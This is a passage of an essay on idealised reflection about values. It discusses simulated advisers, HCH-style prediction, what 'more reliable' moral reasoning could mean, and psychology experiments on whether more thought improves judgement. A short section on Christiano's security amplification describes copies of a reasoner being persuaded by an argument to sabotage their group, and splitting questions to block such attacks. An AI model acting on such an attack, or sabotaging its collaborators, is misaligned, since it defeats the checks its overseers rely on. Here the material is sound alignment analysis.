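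Sobel's remaining objection is that an adviser used to a nearly perfect life might decide that the actual Fred, with his ordinary life, would be better off dead. Someone might similarly undervalue life after a severe brain injury by comparing it with life before. A parliament of such advisers could unanimously make the same mistake.

These defects matter less if the parliament only provides evidence of what is good for Fred, because a badly chosen member then makes that evidence a little worse. But if the vote constitutes what is good for Fred, a different draw of members could change what is good for him without any change in Fred.

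### Choices that every design has to make

All three designs have to specify when the simulation starts, who keeps the person company, what the person can read, how memory works and when to stop. They differ in these choices.

| | One long run | Short runs that consult one another | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting moment | When the record ends | The same for every copy | Many points in one life |
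| Company | Copies, and anyone else the designers include | Copies, and friends within reach for a few days | Different on each path, then the other members |
| Reading matter | Whatever the environment holds or he can compute | A few days' reading, and the copies' answers | Different on each path |
| Memory | Continuous, unless the designers reset it | Only written answers survive | Continuous along each path |
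| Exit | When he reports | After a few days for each copy | After the vote |

None of these entries is purely technical. If virtual Fred starts on the morning after someone has killed his cousin, he begins his thousand years of thinking while grieving. If his library is full of Stoics, he will probably end up valuing calm more than if it were full of Romantic poets. Memory resets would let him read the Stoics and the poets in both orders and compare the results, but somebody would have to decide which version of Fred makes the comparison.

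*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* also covers choices about the simulated person's body. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out of the simulation. But being able to go hungry also seems to be part of what lets people feel for others. Perhaps virtual Fred should get hungry but make no decisions until he has eaten. Some people think best on a walk, so he may need legs and somewhere to walk. The essay concludes that each of these modelling decisions is also a decision about what matters in ethics. It adds that people have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but nobody has trained intuitions about how long to run a simulation. These choices would be harmless if every reasonable setting led Fred to the same verdict, but whether long reflection converges like that is a separate problem.

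### Simulating a mind and predicting its conclusion

Simulating Fred means computing his states in order, from x₀ to xₙ. Someone could instead predict his conclusion by estimating what he would say at xₙ from whatever evidence is available, without computing the states in between. For example, a friend who is sure that Fred will regret a tattoo by the time he is forty is making a prediction without simulating the intervening twenty years.

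*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a program that keeps a log of questions and answers and predicts the answer to each new question. About 99% of the time, the program gives its prediction as the oracle's answer. The rest of the time, the actual Fred spends a few days on the question, using the program as his oracle, and the program adds his answer to the log. If the predictions are perfect, the program's answers satisfy J(Q) = R(Q, J).

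Imperfect predictions are a bigger problem. Christiano pointed out that if the test questions were random strings, nearly all of them would be gibberish. A program could then be right 99.999% of the time and still be wrong about every meaningful question. He proposes having the program generate test questions like those that actually come up. This solves the gibberish problem, but questions that rarely come up would still rarely be tested. If one question in a million concerns Fred's final values, and he answers one question in a hundred himself, he will check a question about his final values only about once in every 100 million questions.

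HCH built from predictions has a similar gap between its definition and what a programmer could make. A commenter on *Humans consulting HCH* described it as a series of levels. The lowest predicts what the person would answer unaided, and each higher level builds on predictions from the one below. The definition refers to the limit of this series, which would take infinitely many rounds of training to reach. In practice, programmers would have to stop after finitely many rounds and hope that further rounds would have changed little.

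Even so, predictions in HCH are easier to check than predictions about a thousand years of thought. The actual Fred can test a prediction about a few days' thought by spending a few days on the question. He can't do the same for a thousand years, and a program has no past examples to learn from, because nobody has ever thought for that long.

Language models let researchers make the easier kind of prediction with little effort. A researcher can give a model a person's past answers or an interview transcript, ask it to complete a survey as that person would, and compare the results with the person's own replies. However close the match, this comparison tests only how well the model represents the person at x₀. Two models could both reproduce all of the Montague's current answers, even if one predicts that his anger will fade over the next century and the other predicts that it will harden.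 A better test would have the models predict how his answers would change after a week of argument, though even a model that passed would be extrapolating from a week to a thousand years.

Prediction might also avoid a moral problem with simulation. If a simulation of Fred is detailed enough to reason, hope and grieve as he does, it may be a person with interests of its own. The long run could then make someone work alone for centuries, the 365,000 copies might each live for one day, and a parliament would have to dissolve after voting. Fred could agree to all this beforehand, but the simulated Freds would have to live through it, and they might change their minds. A coarse prediction of Fred's conclusion probably harms nobody. But a program may need to model his feelings in detail to predict how he would feel about his fiftieth possible life, and nobody knows how detailed a model must be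 before it becomes a person who has those feelings.

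## What "more reliable" reasoning can mean

Christiano hoped that a careful person would remove errors faster than they appeared, but this leaves open what would count as an error when a Montague thinks about whether to keep wanting revenge. People who want the Montague's thinking to be more reliable could mean any of six things.

| Meaning of "more reliable" | What it needs | Does it apply to final values? |
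|---|---|---|
| Fewer slips by the person's own rules | Rules definite enough to show when a step breaks them | Only as far as the person has such rules about what to value |
| Conclusions that are more often true | A truth that does not depend on the thinking | Yes, if there are independent facts about value; not on idealising subjectivism |
| Greater consistency | A list of what the person accepts, and logic | Yes |
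| The same answer on repeated runs | A decision about what may vary between runs | Yes |
| Resistance to manipulation | A line between persuading someone and manipulating them | Only once somebody has drawn the line |
| Conformity to standards the person endorses | Such standards, and a choice of when the person must endorse them | Yes, where the standards agree with one another |

A thermometer that always shows the right temperature also gives the same reading twice in the same water and matches every other accurate thermometer, so accuracy brings the other virtues with it. If there is no independent truth about final values, the six virtues need not occur together, and a procedure can improve on one while getting worse on another. David Enoch's complaint that subjectivists have no good reason to idealise starts from this difference.

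### The suit and the two children

Suppose a man called Giovanni accepts three judgements that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in an essay on why people who don't believe in objective moral truths should bother with ethics. Giovanni thinks it would be wrong to let a child drown in front of him to keep an expensive suit dry (his rescue judgement). He thinks it is all right to buy an expensive suit when the same money would save a distant child (his purchase judgement). He sees no morally significant difference between the two cases (his parity judgement).

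The three judgements cannot all be right. If the cases really don't differ, he may put the suit before both children or before neither. If he drops the purchase judgement, he has to give the money away. If he drops the parity judgement, he can buy the suit, but he now believes in a moral difference that he has yet to find. If he drops the rescue judgement, he may stand on the bank and watch the child drown. Most people would reject that option at once because it is monstrous, even though it is as consistent as the other two.

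### Slips and majority votes

Arbital compares working out what is right to counting apples. Someone who counts six apples and gets seven has carried out their counting procedure badly. If a pill made them believe there were seven apples, there would still be six. Likewise, a pill that made you think it right to murder children in secret would not make it right, so that could not be a reason to take the pill. By "right" you mean whatever your present procedure would give if you carried it out properly, and the pill would only make you follow a different procedure.

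On this account, a more reliable thinker carries out the same procedure with fewer slips. The idea suits counting because the rule for counting gives an answer for every table. Giovanni's rules may not be so definite. If he is trying to treat cases alike unless he can name a difference, he slipped when he approved of buying the suit. If he is trying to go by his feelings about each case, his mistake was instead the general remark that the cases don't differ. Both descriptions fit everything he has done so far, so somebody has to decide which procedure is his before anyone can count his slips.

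Where a person does have definite rules, small slips add up quickly over a long run. As an illustration, suppose a thinker makes one slip in every 1,000 steps, at random, so that the chance of a slip at any step is p = 0.001. The chance of getting through n steps without a slip is

(1 − p)ⁿ,

which is 0.37 for 1,000 steps and 0.00005 for 10,000. At one step a minute without rest, 10,000 steps take about a week, so a week of thought would almost certainly contain a slip.

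Engineers deal with the same problem in computers. Lyons describes a design in which three identical modules do the same job and a circuit passes on the answer that most of them give. It works as long as no more than one module fails. If three people check each step of an argument in this way, a step goes wrong only when exactly two of them slip, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or when all three do, which has probability p³. Together these make

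3p² − 2p³,

or about three slips in a million steps. A run of 10,000 steps is then clean with probability 0.97.

A thousand years at a step a minute is about 526 million steps, and three checkers would still let through about 1,600 slips. But nine checkers could vote in three groups of three, and the three results could then be put to a second vote. A step would go wrong only if at least two groups got it wrong, and the probability of getting through the thousand years without a slip would be 0.986. So if slips were random and independent, Fred could think for a very long time with little risk of error.

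The arithmetic is too pessimistic in assuming that one slip spoils the conclusion and that nobody notices it later. It is also too optimistic, because it assumes that a vote will produce a majority. Three of Lyons's modules always produce one, because each answers only yes or no. But three copies of Giovanni, asked how much a distant life is worth to him, could give three different figures, all of them reasonable.

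The independence of the checkers matters even more. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines many copies of himself working together. On one day in a million, a copy might feel an irresistible urge to cause destruction, and the others could overrule it. But if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the group, the same argument will persuade the other copies who see it, so having more of them check it doesn't help.

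Even a small proportion of shared slips makes a clean run much less likely. Suppose a tenth of the slips affect all three checkers at once, so that they all go wrong together at one step in 10,000. The chance of a clean run of 10,000 steps then falls from 0.97 to 0.36, and adding more checkers cannot raise it above 0.37.

For final values, it is also hard to tell whether a shared tendency is a mistake at all. Giovanni cares more about a child he can see, and so do his three copies, so they will all vote to help the child in front of them. If his extra concern is a bias, the vote makes it seem more credible without correcting it, but if it is part of what he values, the vote rightly protects it from passing moods. Averaging a thousand readings won't reveal that bathroom scales read two kilos heavy, but testing them with a known weight will. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether Giovanni's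 extra concern is a bias.

### Truth and consistency

People who believe in independent moral truths think there is such a weight, even if nobody can find it. In their view at least one of Giovanni's judgements is false, though they still have to find out which, and his thinking is more reliable the more often it identifies the false ones. Carlsmith mentions a friend who holds this view and takes the case very seriously, but says he would not if he stopped believing in moral truths. Carlsmith assumes the friend would then buy the suit, without claiming to have found a moral difference between the children. For such a person, the judgements need repair only if there is a moral truth to get right.

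Under idealising subjectivism, "more reliable" can hardly mean "more likely to reach the truth", because no correct answer exists independently of what the procedure produces. Carlsmith compares this to making a map with no territory, where the correct map is the one we would draw after spending ages thinking about what to draw. If our thinking drifted towards maximising the number of bricks and stayed there, maximising bricks would be the right answer.

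Giovanni's factual beliefs can still be true or false. He may discover that the price of a suit would not save anybody, for example because the charity wastes its money. The two cases would then differ, and he could keep his other two judgements. But if the charity works as advertised, more facts of this kind will not settle the matter.

Consistency can be a standard for reasoning even if there are no moral truths, and Carlsmith argues that in its literal form it is not a matter of taste either. Someone who has decided both to buy the suit and not to buy it has no policy, rather than an unusual one, since he will do one or the other. Similarly, a person cannot blame everyone who lets a nearby child drown and no one who buys a suit, yet treat the two groups alike.

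Carlsmith is replying to the idea that people make their values consistent because they happen to like consistency. He quotes Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, who finds that he cares more about his close friends, disapproves of caring more about some people because of accidents of time and place, and also cares about resolving inconsistencies like this one. Carlsmith worries that if consistency is only one of the things a person cares about, other things, such as love for one's friends, should sometimes outweigh it.

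A person can, however, act on preferences that run in a circle. The woman who would pay to keep swapping her pictures in a circle has a policy, though it costs her money. Carlsmith used to think this expense was a good argument against such preferences, but now finds it less convincing. If she sees the swaps coming, she can pick one picture and keep it. Even if she occasionally fails to, she may care more about each of her preferences than about the money.

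Circular preferences cause more trouble when outcomes depend on chance. In Carlsmith's example, someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. A red ticket gives an even chance of an apple or a pear, and a blue ticket gives an even chance of an orange or a grape. The red ticket looks better because apples beat oranges and pears beat grapes. The blue ticket also looks better because grapes beat apples and oranges beat pears. If the person always prefers a ticket whose prizes beat the other's when paired like this, they contradict themselves by preferring each ticket to the other.

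Giovanni can't be consistent while keeping all of his conflicting attitudes. Any of the three repairs would make him consistent, but Carlsmith points out that each requires giving up something he really cared about.

### Getting the same answer every time

Yudkowsky uses two terms that separate repeatability from consistency. A volition is "spread" when it is unpredictable or random, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. It is "muddled" when it contradicts itself, as when Fred will not want the banana if he gets one but will complain if he doesn't. Fred would still be muddled even if this response could be predicted perfectly on every run.

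Suppose many simulated Giovannis think about the suit for a year each, and 60% of them drop the parity judgement, 30% drop the purchase judgement and 10% drop the rescue judgement. Two runs picked at random agree with probability

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46,

which is poor. But it is easy to improve. If the procedure runs 101 Giovannis and reports what more than half of them conclude, it will report that the two children differ about 98% of the time. Nobody has thought any better than before, and four Giovannis in ten still disagree. The procedure has become very reliable at reporting the commonest answer, and whether the commonest answer deserves to win is a separate matter.

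The figures also depend on what changes from one run to the next. If nothing changes and chance plays no part, every run ends the same way and the test is uninformative. The runs could differ in the weather, what Giovanni had for breakfast, or the order in which he reads his books. Most people would be troubled to learn that the outcome depended on his breakfast. They might be less troubled if the outcomes differed because in one run he had spent ten years as a doctor in a poor country, since that could have taught him something.

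When there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI in Yudkowsky's plan would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way, rather than guess. This treats disagreement between runs as a sign that there may be no answer yet, which seems wiser than hiding the disagreement with a vote. Still, agreement would not be enough, because the leaves of Yudkowsky's potted plant might wave westward in every run without any reasoning behind it.

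### Valid arguments and arguments that only change a mind

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky argues that for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, at least one possible mind would not accept it. He therefore rejects the idea that valid arguments differ from Arbital's brain-hacking spirals in that they would persuade anybody who thought clearly. Arbital's example is a machine that only wants to make paperclips. It can understand every moral argument perfectly and go on making paperclips, without any error of logic or fact. If valid arguments had to change what the machine does, no moral argument would be valid.

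Persuading the person whose values are at stake is too easy a test of reliable reasoning, because the spirals would pass it. We therefore have to look at how the persuasion works. This is straightforward when there is a right answer to compare with. If a fiery speaker convinces Fred that two and two make five, the speech has misled him, whatever he now thinks of it.

It is much harder to say which reasoning is more reliable when the subject is values. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, who care only about themselves, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. Anna, who wants to help others, learns that it would convert her too. She now regards the book as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had shown her a better way to live. Even if she is certain that the book would convert her, she may still not know whether an idealisation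 procedure should include it.

Suppose people who spend time in a machine that produces intense bliss tend to come to believe that nothing else is worth as much. The machine sends strong reward signals to the brain, but good food, travel and falling in love also work through reward. A person who now cares about more than pleasure could see the change as an addiction, or as a discovery of how good these experiences are, like the discovery someone makes on first tasting pineapple.

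The researcher Carl Shulman suggested asking whether the persuasion would have worked for any content at all. If a speaker or a pattern of pixels could have convinced Fred of anything, that counts against the persuasion. This test rules out the spirals and speakers who rely on rhythm and volume. But it also counts against people's attachment to the town they grew up in, since they would have become just as attached to a different town, and few would want to idealise that attachment away. The novel passes the test because it works through its content, and the same author could probably not have used it to turn Anna into a stamp collector. The verdict on the bliss machine depends on how the machine is described, because it makes people value the machine itself, but the same reward signals might attach them to stamps instead.

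The test also loses its usual justification. People distrust a method that can prove anything because its results have no connection with the truth. A subjectivist thinks there is no independent truth about final values, so they need another reason to distrust such a method.

Shulman's test can also conflict with Sidgwick's call for vividness, as in Giovanni's case. A charity shows him a photograph of a child, and he weeps and decides to give the money away. The same photograph would have raised money for a charity that does nothing, so it looks suspect by Shulman's test. But it may also have given him the vividness Sidgwick asked for, by making the child real to him rather than an abstraction. It is hard to remove everything that affects his feelings without removing that vividness too.

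Christiano proposes a way to protect copies from bad arguments without anyone having to recognise those arguments. He defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a copy stop cooperating, and suggests splitting questions into parts too simple to contain one. Ten people writing test questions full time could check about two million a year. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He admits that splitting questions can make the answers worse, as when a French sentence is translated by people who each see only part of it.

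Moral arguments may have the same problem. If one copy of Giovanni considers only the drowning child and another considers only the suit in the shop, neither has any reason to feel uneasy. Only a copy who considers both can see the conflict. Splitting up the question would protect Giovanni against good arguments as much as against manipulative ones. Christiano's definition of an attack also relies on knowing what cooperation is, and there is no similar agreement about what it would mean for an argument to leave Giovanni's values intact.

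One could even regard the three judgements as an attack. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagines a philosopher jumping out of the bushes and demanding his wallet. The philosopher has a proof that anyone who keeps his wallet, and who thinks drowning kittens is worse than petting them, must give everything in the world to geese. Alexander would rather walk away than follow a system of axioms to a terrible conclusion. A Giovanni who was very hard to manipulate might respond the same way to anyone who brought up drowning children in a tailor's shop, and leave his three judgements unchanged.

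Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, since people are right to protect what they love from a clever trick. But walking away from the argument does not let Giovanni keep all three judgements. He can decline to give a general view about children and suits, but in the shop he will still either buy the suit or not.

### The person's own standards

Arbital proposes drawing the line by Anna's own standards, but she could reasonably endorse either a rule against books that make people selfish or a rule that she should read anything free of falsehoods. Each rule would give her a different idealised self.

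A person can endorse one standard of reasoning while following another. A gambler may follow the rule that red is due after a long run of black, even though he fully accepts that past spins don't affect the next one. If he followed this rule more reliably, he would bet on red more regularly, but the standard he endorses implies that he should stop.

If Giovanni endorses the standard that distance alone never makes a moral difference, he can't drop the parity judgement merely because one child is far away. He has to find some other difference, such as being the only person on the bank while thousands of people could help the distant child. If he decides that this doesn't matter either, he has to give up the suit. But 60% of the simulated Giovannis dropped the parity judgement, and if many of them did so because of the distance, they broke his standard. Counting their votes would let him buy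 the suit, even though a procedure that held him to his standard would not.

Giovanni may also endorse standards that conflict. Perhaps he believes as well that no sound morality could condemn nearly everyone who leads an ordinary decent life, and this belief favours the suit. He could try to settle the conflict with a further standard about which standards come first, but he may be undecided about that too.

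It is also unclear why standards should always override judgements. Giovanni's rule about distance and his feeling that he may buy a suit are both his attitudes. People often let a method overrule a feeling, but they sometimes abandon a method because it would require giving up something they treasure. If Giovanni's standards determine his idealised values, those standards can never be mistaken, so he cannot correct them in this way.

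Giovanni can't use the standards he would endorse after thinking more to choose a procedure for that thinking, because he needs a procedure to find out what those standards are. It is also not enough that the improved Giovanni approves of the procedure that made him. Anna the egoist approves of the novel, and a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would presumably be grateful for the brainwashing. Arbital confidently states that "whichever procedure leads to the most paperclips" cannot be the right way to determine what is right. Almost everyone shares that confidence, but it comes from the values we have now.

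### Borrowing standards from mathematics and science

Because it is so hard to choose standards for values directly, one proposal is to reason about values using habits that have worked in other fields. Mathematicians, physicists and statisticians can often check their answers, so people know something about which habits of reasoning succeed in those fields.

Many methods for making reasoning more reliable can easily be applied to values. Writing out the steps, defining terms and asking someone else to look for mistakes reduce slips in any subject. Giovanni can also use statistics to estimate how likely his money is to save a life. None of this involves a final value, except perhaps his wish to avoid mistakes.

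Simplicity is harder to carry over to moral judgements. Suppose one principle says that Giovanni should save a life whenever it costs no more than a suit, which covers both children. Another adds "if the child is in front of him". The longer principle fits his judgements about rescuing and buying, but the shorter one conflicts with his judgement about buying. Statisticians distrust a curve that bends to pass through every point, because it usually predicts new points badly. By analogy, Giovanni should distrust the extra clause and give away the money.

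Carlsmith objects that science values a simple curve because it is a better guide to the truth, and he sees no reason to apply that norm where there is no independent truth to find. A person could draw whatever curve fits all their intuitions, however crooked, or not draw one at all. Ethics is not an attempt to predict one's own reactions, some of which may be predictably wrong, so it is not enough that the shorter principle may better predict how Giovanni will react to cases he has not met yet. If he only wants to know how he will react to a new case, he can wait until it comes up.

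Carlsmith also considers the reply that slaveholders could have said the same thing. A person who goes by gut feeling in each case has no way to discover that the feelings are bad, and demanding general principles has at times exposed cruelty that custom had made people comfortable with. This is a powerful reason to want principles, but it doesn't show that simpler ones are better, since slaveholders could also have had a very simple principle. Calling the feelings bad also requires a standard for judging them, which a person who denies independent moral truth has yet to supply.

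Simple theories have a good record in physics. People who believe in moral truth are better placed to borrow from science here, but they have to assume that moral truths are simple in the same way. Nobody has a list of known moral truths on which to test this.

Giovanni could also adopt simplicity as a standard of his own, because he admires it or finds exceptions suspicious. Its authority then comes from him, not from its success in physics, and he may limit it, for example by refusing to let it overrule his rescue judgement. A physicist who prefers the simpler of two theories may later learn from an experiment that she chose wrongly, but if Giovanni prefers the simpler principle and gives away the price of the suit, he can learn only what happened to the money and how he feels about having given it.

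## What experiments show about more time to think

Christiano believes that a careful person removes errors faster than they appear. This is partly a claim about psychology, and psychologists have tested small versions of it. They give one group more time than another, or ask one group to think harder, and compare what the two groups then prefer. The extra thought may correct mistakes, entrench people's initial views, add noise or change nothing. Experimenters need a standard for better answers to judge whether a change is a correction, and different experiments use different standards.

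### Thinking alone

In the 1970s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser studied what happens when people think about something without learning anything new about it. In a 1973 experiment, he and a colleague introduced participants to a likeable or a dislikeable partner, then gave some of them time to think about the partner and distracted the others. Compared with the distracted participants, those who had time to think had a better opinion of a likeable partner and a worse opinion of a dislikeable one.

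Thinking about something can make a person's attitude towards it more extreme, which psychologists call the mere thought effect. To look for its cause, Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and number of cognitions as determinants of attitude change*, described fictitious people to 64 participants using either four or eight adjectives. With four adjectives, thinking made attitudes clearly more extreme than distraction did. With eight, the difference was not statistically significant. They hypothesised that thinking produces further beliefs that agree with the first impression. Perhaps people can add more of these beliefs when the description is short. For example, someone who hears only that a stranger is kind can also imagine him as a loyal friend.

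According to Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), Tesser explained the effect by proposing that thinking about something makes a person's evaluation of it more consistent. That is an improvement if "more reliable" means more consistent. But the participants had no new evidence about their partners, so their opinions were no better supported than before. The opinions had only become entrenched, as a Montague's would if he spent a year dwelling on his grievance against the Capulets.

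Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, note that researchers have repeatedly demonstrated this effect, and suggest that people's judgements of their own thoughts help to explain it. Lord and Rebollar (2022) asked some people to attribute personality traits to supporters and opponents of legal abortion, and others only to list synonyms for traits. Those who attributed traits reported warmer attitudes towards people who agreed with them and colder attitudes towards people who did not.

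Thinking alone may not always strengthen a first impression. *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change* (Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the attitudes people have from the attitudes they would like to have. If the attitudes people would like to have guide changes in the ones they do have, time alone might weaken Fred's hatred of Steve, because Fred wishes he did not hate.

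### Looking for reasons

People can also spend the time asking why they like what they do. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed their reasons agreed with the experts less than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

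Wilson and Schooler offer a different explanation for each kind of thinking. Analysing reasons can draw people's attention to features that are poor guides to a good choice. Rating many features can make all the options look about equally good. Sidgwick's chooser might run into the second problem because there are so many possible lives to compare.

Thinking made the students less reliable if expert opinion is the truth about jam, but an expert can't tell a student that he is wrong about which jam he enjoys. The comparison with experts means more to someone who accepts Mill's test of competent judges, because the experts have tasted more jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a change of attitude doesn't by itself show that thinking about reasons is harmful, and that the new attitudes might even be better informed and less impulsive. They worry because they assume that people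 left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences, which reflection can then disturb.

*Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification* (Min, 2005) found that mere thought made attitudes slightly more extreme, while analysing reasons made them slightly less extreme. An instruction to simulate Fred "thinking for a year" is therefore incomplete, because the result may depend on whether he spends the year dwelling on his feelings or analysing his reasons.

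### A weekend in company

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, which gives people much more time to think but also changes several other things. The organisers survey a sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues held one called America in One Room, in which more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing subjects such as immigration and health care. A control group answered the same questions without attending. Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most.

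Tesser's participants became more extreme when they thought alone, while these voters mostly became more moderate. We can't attribute the voters' change to the extra time, because they also had new information and one another's company. Some of the change was probably correction, since a person who learns what a policy costs may see that it will not achieve what they want. Some may have come from sitting next to likeable people who disagreed. Yudkowsky's phrase "grown up farther together" includes this second influence in the improvement, but someone who wants to know what Fred would conclude on his own might regard it as interference.

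### Quick and considered answers to moral dilemmas

Most experiments on moral judgement use dilemmas in which someone can save several people by harming one. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop it by pushing one person off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of flipping the switch and disapprove of pushing. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their overall outcome, would approve of both.

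The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that quick, emotional thinking tends to lead people to judge that pushing is wrong, and that slower, effortful thinking tends to lead them to the consequentialist answer. If he is right, giving people more time should make their answers more consequentialist.

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tested this without changing the time available. They used a short test with tempting wrong answers. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They expected people who had just caught themselves in such a mistake to be more careful with the next question. One of the dilemmas concerned a submarine captain who can save his crew only by shooting a dying crewman, so that the oxygen lasts. Pereira (2024),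 *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, gives the original figures. On a seven-point scale of acceptability, people who took the test first rated such actions at 3.77 on average, compared with 3.25 for people who faced the dilemmas first.

The result has not held up well. Pereira describes an attempt to repeat it with about 300 people that found averages of 3.19 and 2.99, a difference too small to be significant, and another in which the difference went slightly the other way. Paxton and colleagues found the effect again in 2014 with a different dilemma, but with only 17 people. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the original study and records both as failures.

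Their second experiment matters more for idealisation because it tested whether time helps people tell good arguments from bad ones. The participants (142, according to Sykora's *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*) read about consenting adult siblings who have sex, together with either a strong or a weak argument that this was acceptable. The strength of the argument made a difference only to people who had extra time to think about it. If this were generally true, time would protect people against bad arguments while still letting good ones persuade them, which is what Arbital's condition about brain-hacking requires.

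But *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment: Two Preregistered Replications* (2022) reports that the pattern did not recur in two samples of Czech students, one of 347 and one of 717. The students had either no time or two minutes to consider the argument, and the extra time made no difference in either experiment. In the larger sample, the strong argument was very slightly more persuasive, with or without the two minutes.

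An experiment that compares two groups' averages can miss some changes of mind. If ten people switch to the consequentialist answer and ten switch away from it, the average stays the same. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) avoided this problem by asking the same people twice, first under time pressure while they remembered a pattern of dots, and then with time to think. Most people kept their first answer, and those who gave the consequentialist answer after thinking had usually given it the first time too. They might have kept it only to seem consistent, but a separate group that answered only once gave consequentialist answers at nearly the same rate (85.4%, against 84.5% of final answers in the main experiment).

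*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with a total of 14,003 participants. The studies encouraged careful thought or interfered with it, for example by setting deadlines, tiring people or making them memorise things. Participants in the more thoughtful groups gave slightly more consequentialist answers, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, which was not quite statistically significant. With an effect of that size, if one person were chosen at random from each group, the person from the more thoughtful group would give the more consequentialist answer about 52 times in 100. There were also signs that small studies with unwelcome results had gone unpublished. One correction for this reduced the effect to about zero, and another reversed it, though the second is known to correct too much.

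Time to think can still affect some moral choices. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, Persson and Tinghög (2023) had about 1,500 people divide money between themselves and a stranger, either within seven seconds or after waiting at least seven. In one choice, participants could take 10 each, or take 10 and let the stranger have 18. Of the hurried participants, 64% chose the equal split, compared with 56% of those who had to wait. Time had no reliable effect on the same people's views on matters such as selling kidneys.

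The percentages are consistent with two explanations. The hurried participants may not have had time to notice that the unequal split cost them nothing, in which case the delay corrected a mistake about means. Or they may have noticed but disliked getting less than someone else, and the dislike faded within seconds. In that case, the delay changed how much weight they gave to equality, and whether this was an improvement depends on which of the two attitudes the person would endorse.

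Other experiments suggest that more thought does not steadily shift people from following rules to weighing outcomes. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on research in which thinking about reasons made people more responsive to moral norms but no more responsive to consequences. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024), people could pay to punish a partner in a game where each could cooperate or cheat. Time pressure made moral punishment less common, which gives some reason to doubt that the Montague would give up revenge as soon as he stopped to think.

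### Philosophers and the order of questions

Philosophers have much more practice with such cases than most people. *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether practice and reflection protect them from irrelevant influences. The study recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants saw two cases in random order: the switch case, and one in which someone makes a person fall in front of the trolley by pushing him or opening a trapdoor.

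Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Flipping the switch averaged 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Participants gave pushing and switching the same rating 24% of the time if they saw the switch first, and 45% of the time if they saw the push first.

Wording mattered even more. One problem offered a choice between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers whose first problem of this kind described the options by how many would die, 79% chose the gamble, compared with 32% of those whose first problem described them by how many would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

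Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other participants, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case compared with 49. They were also less likely to rate the two trolley cases the same (39% compared with 54%), so the extra thought changed their answers. But it did not make them less sensitive to the order or wording of the cases, and neither did training in philosophy, expertise on these problems or a stable opinion formed beforehand. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post in Daily Nous, says later studies have confirmed the findings.

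If "more reliable" means giving the same answer on repeated runs, this result is a failure to remove noise. It also counts against reflection by the participants' own standards if philosophers would not accept the order of two questions as a reason for an answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman assume they would not, which seems safe for order. Wording is less clear, because someone might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would be a good reason to avoid the gamble. But then the wording should have mattered just as much in the second problem. It mattered less there, as answers moved towards those that people gave to the opposite wording when it came first.

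Some of these influences also affected the philosophers' principles. Of those who had seen the trapdoor case, 32% said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who had seen the push case. So the principles a person holds in reflective equilibrium may depend on which cases they happened to see recently. The evidence is mixed, however. In an earlier study, the order of cases changed how many philosophers accepted that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, but this effect did not recur in 2015.

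### Slow thought about fast impressions

*Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) later argued that it is a fallacy to assume, as much of this research does, that slow, deliberate thinking is correct by definition. Psychologists call such thinking "System 2".

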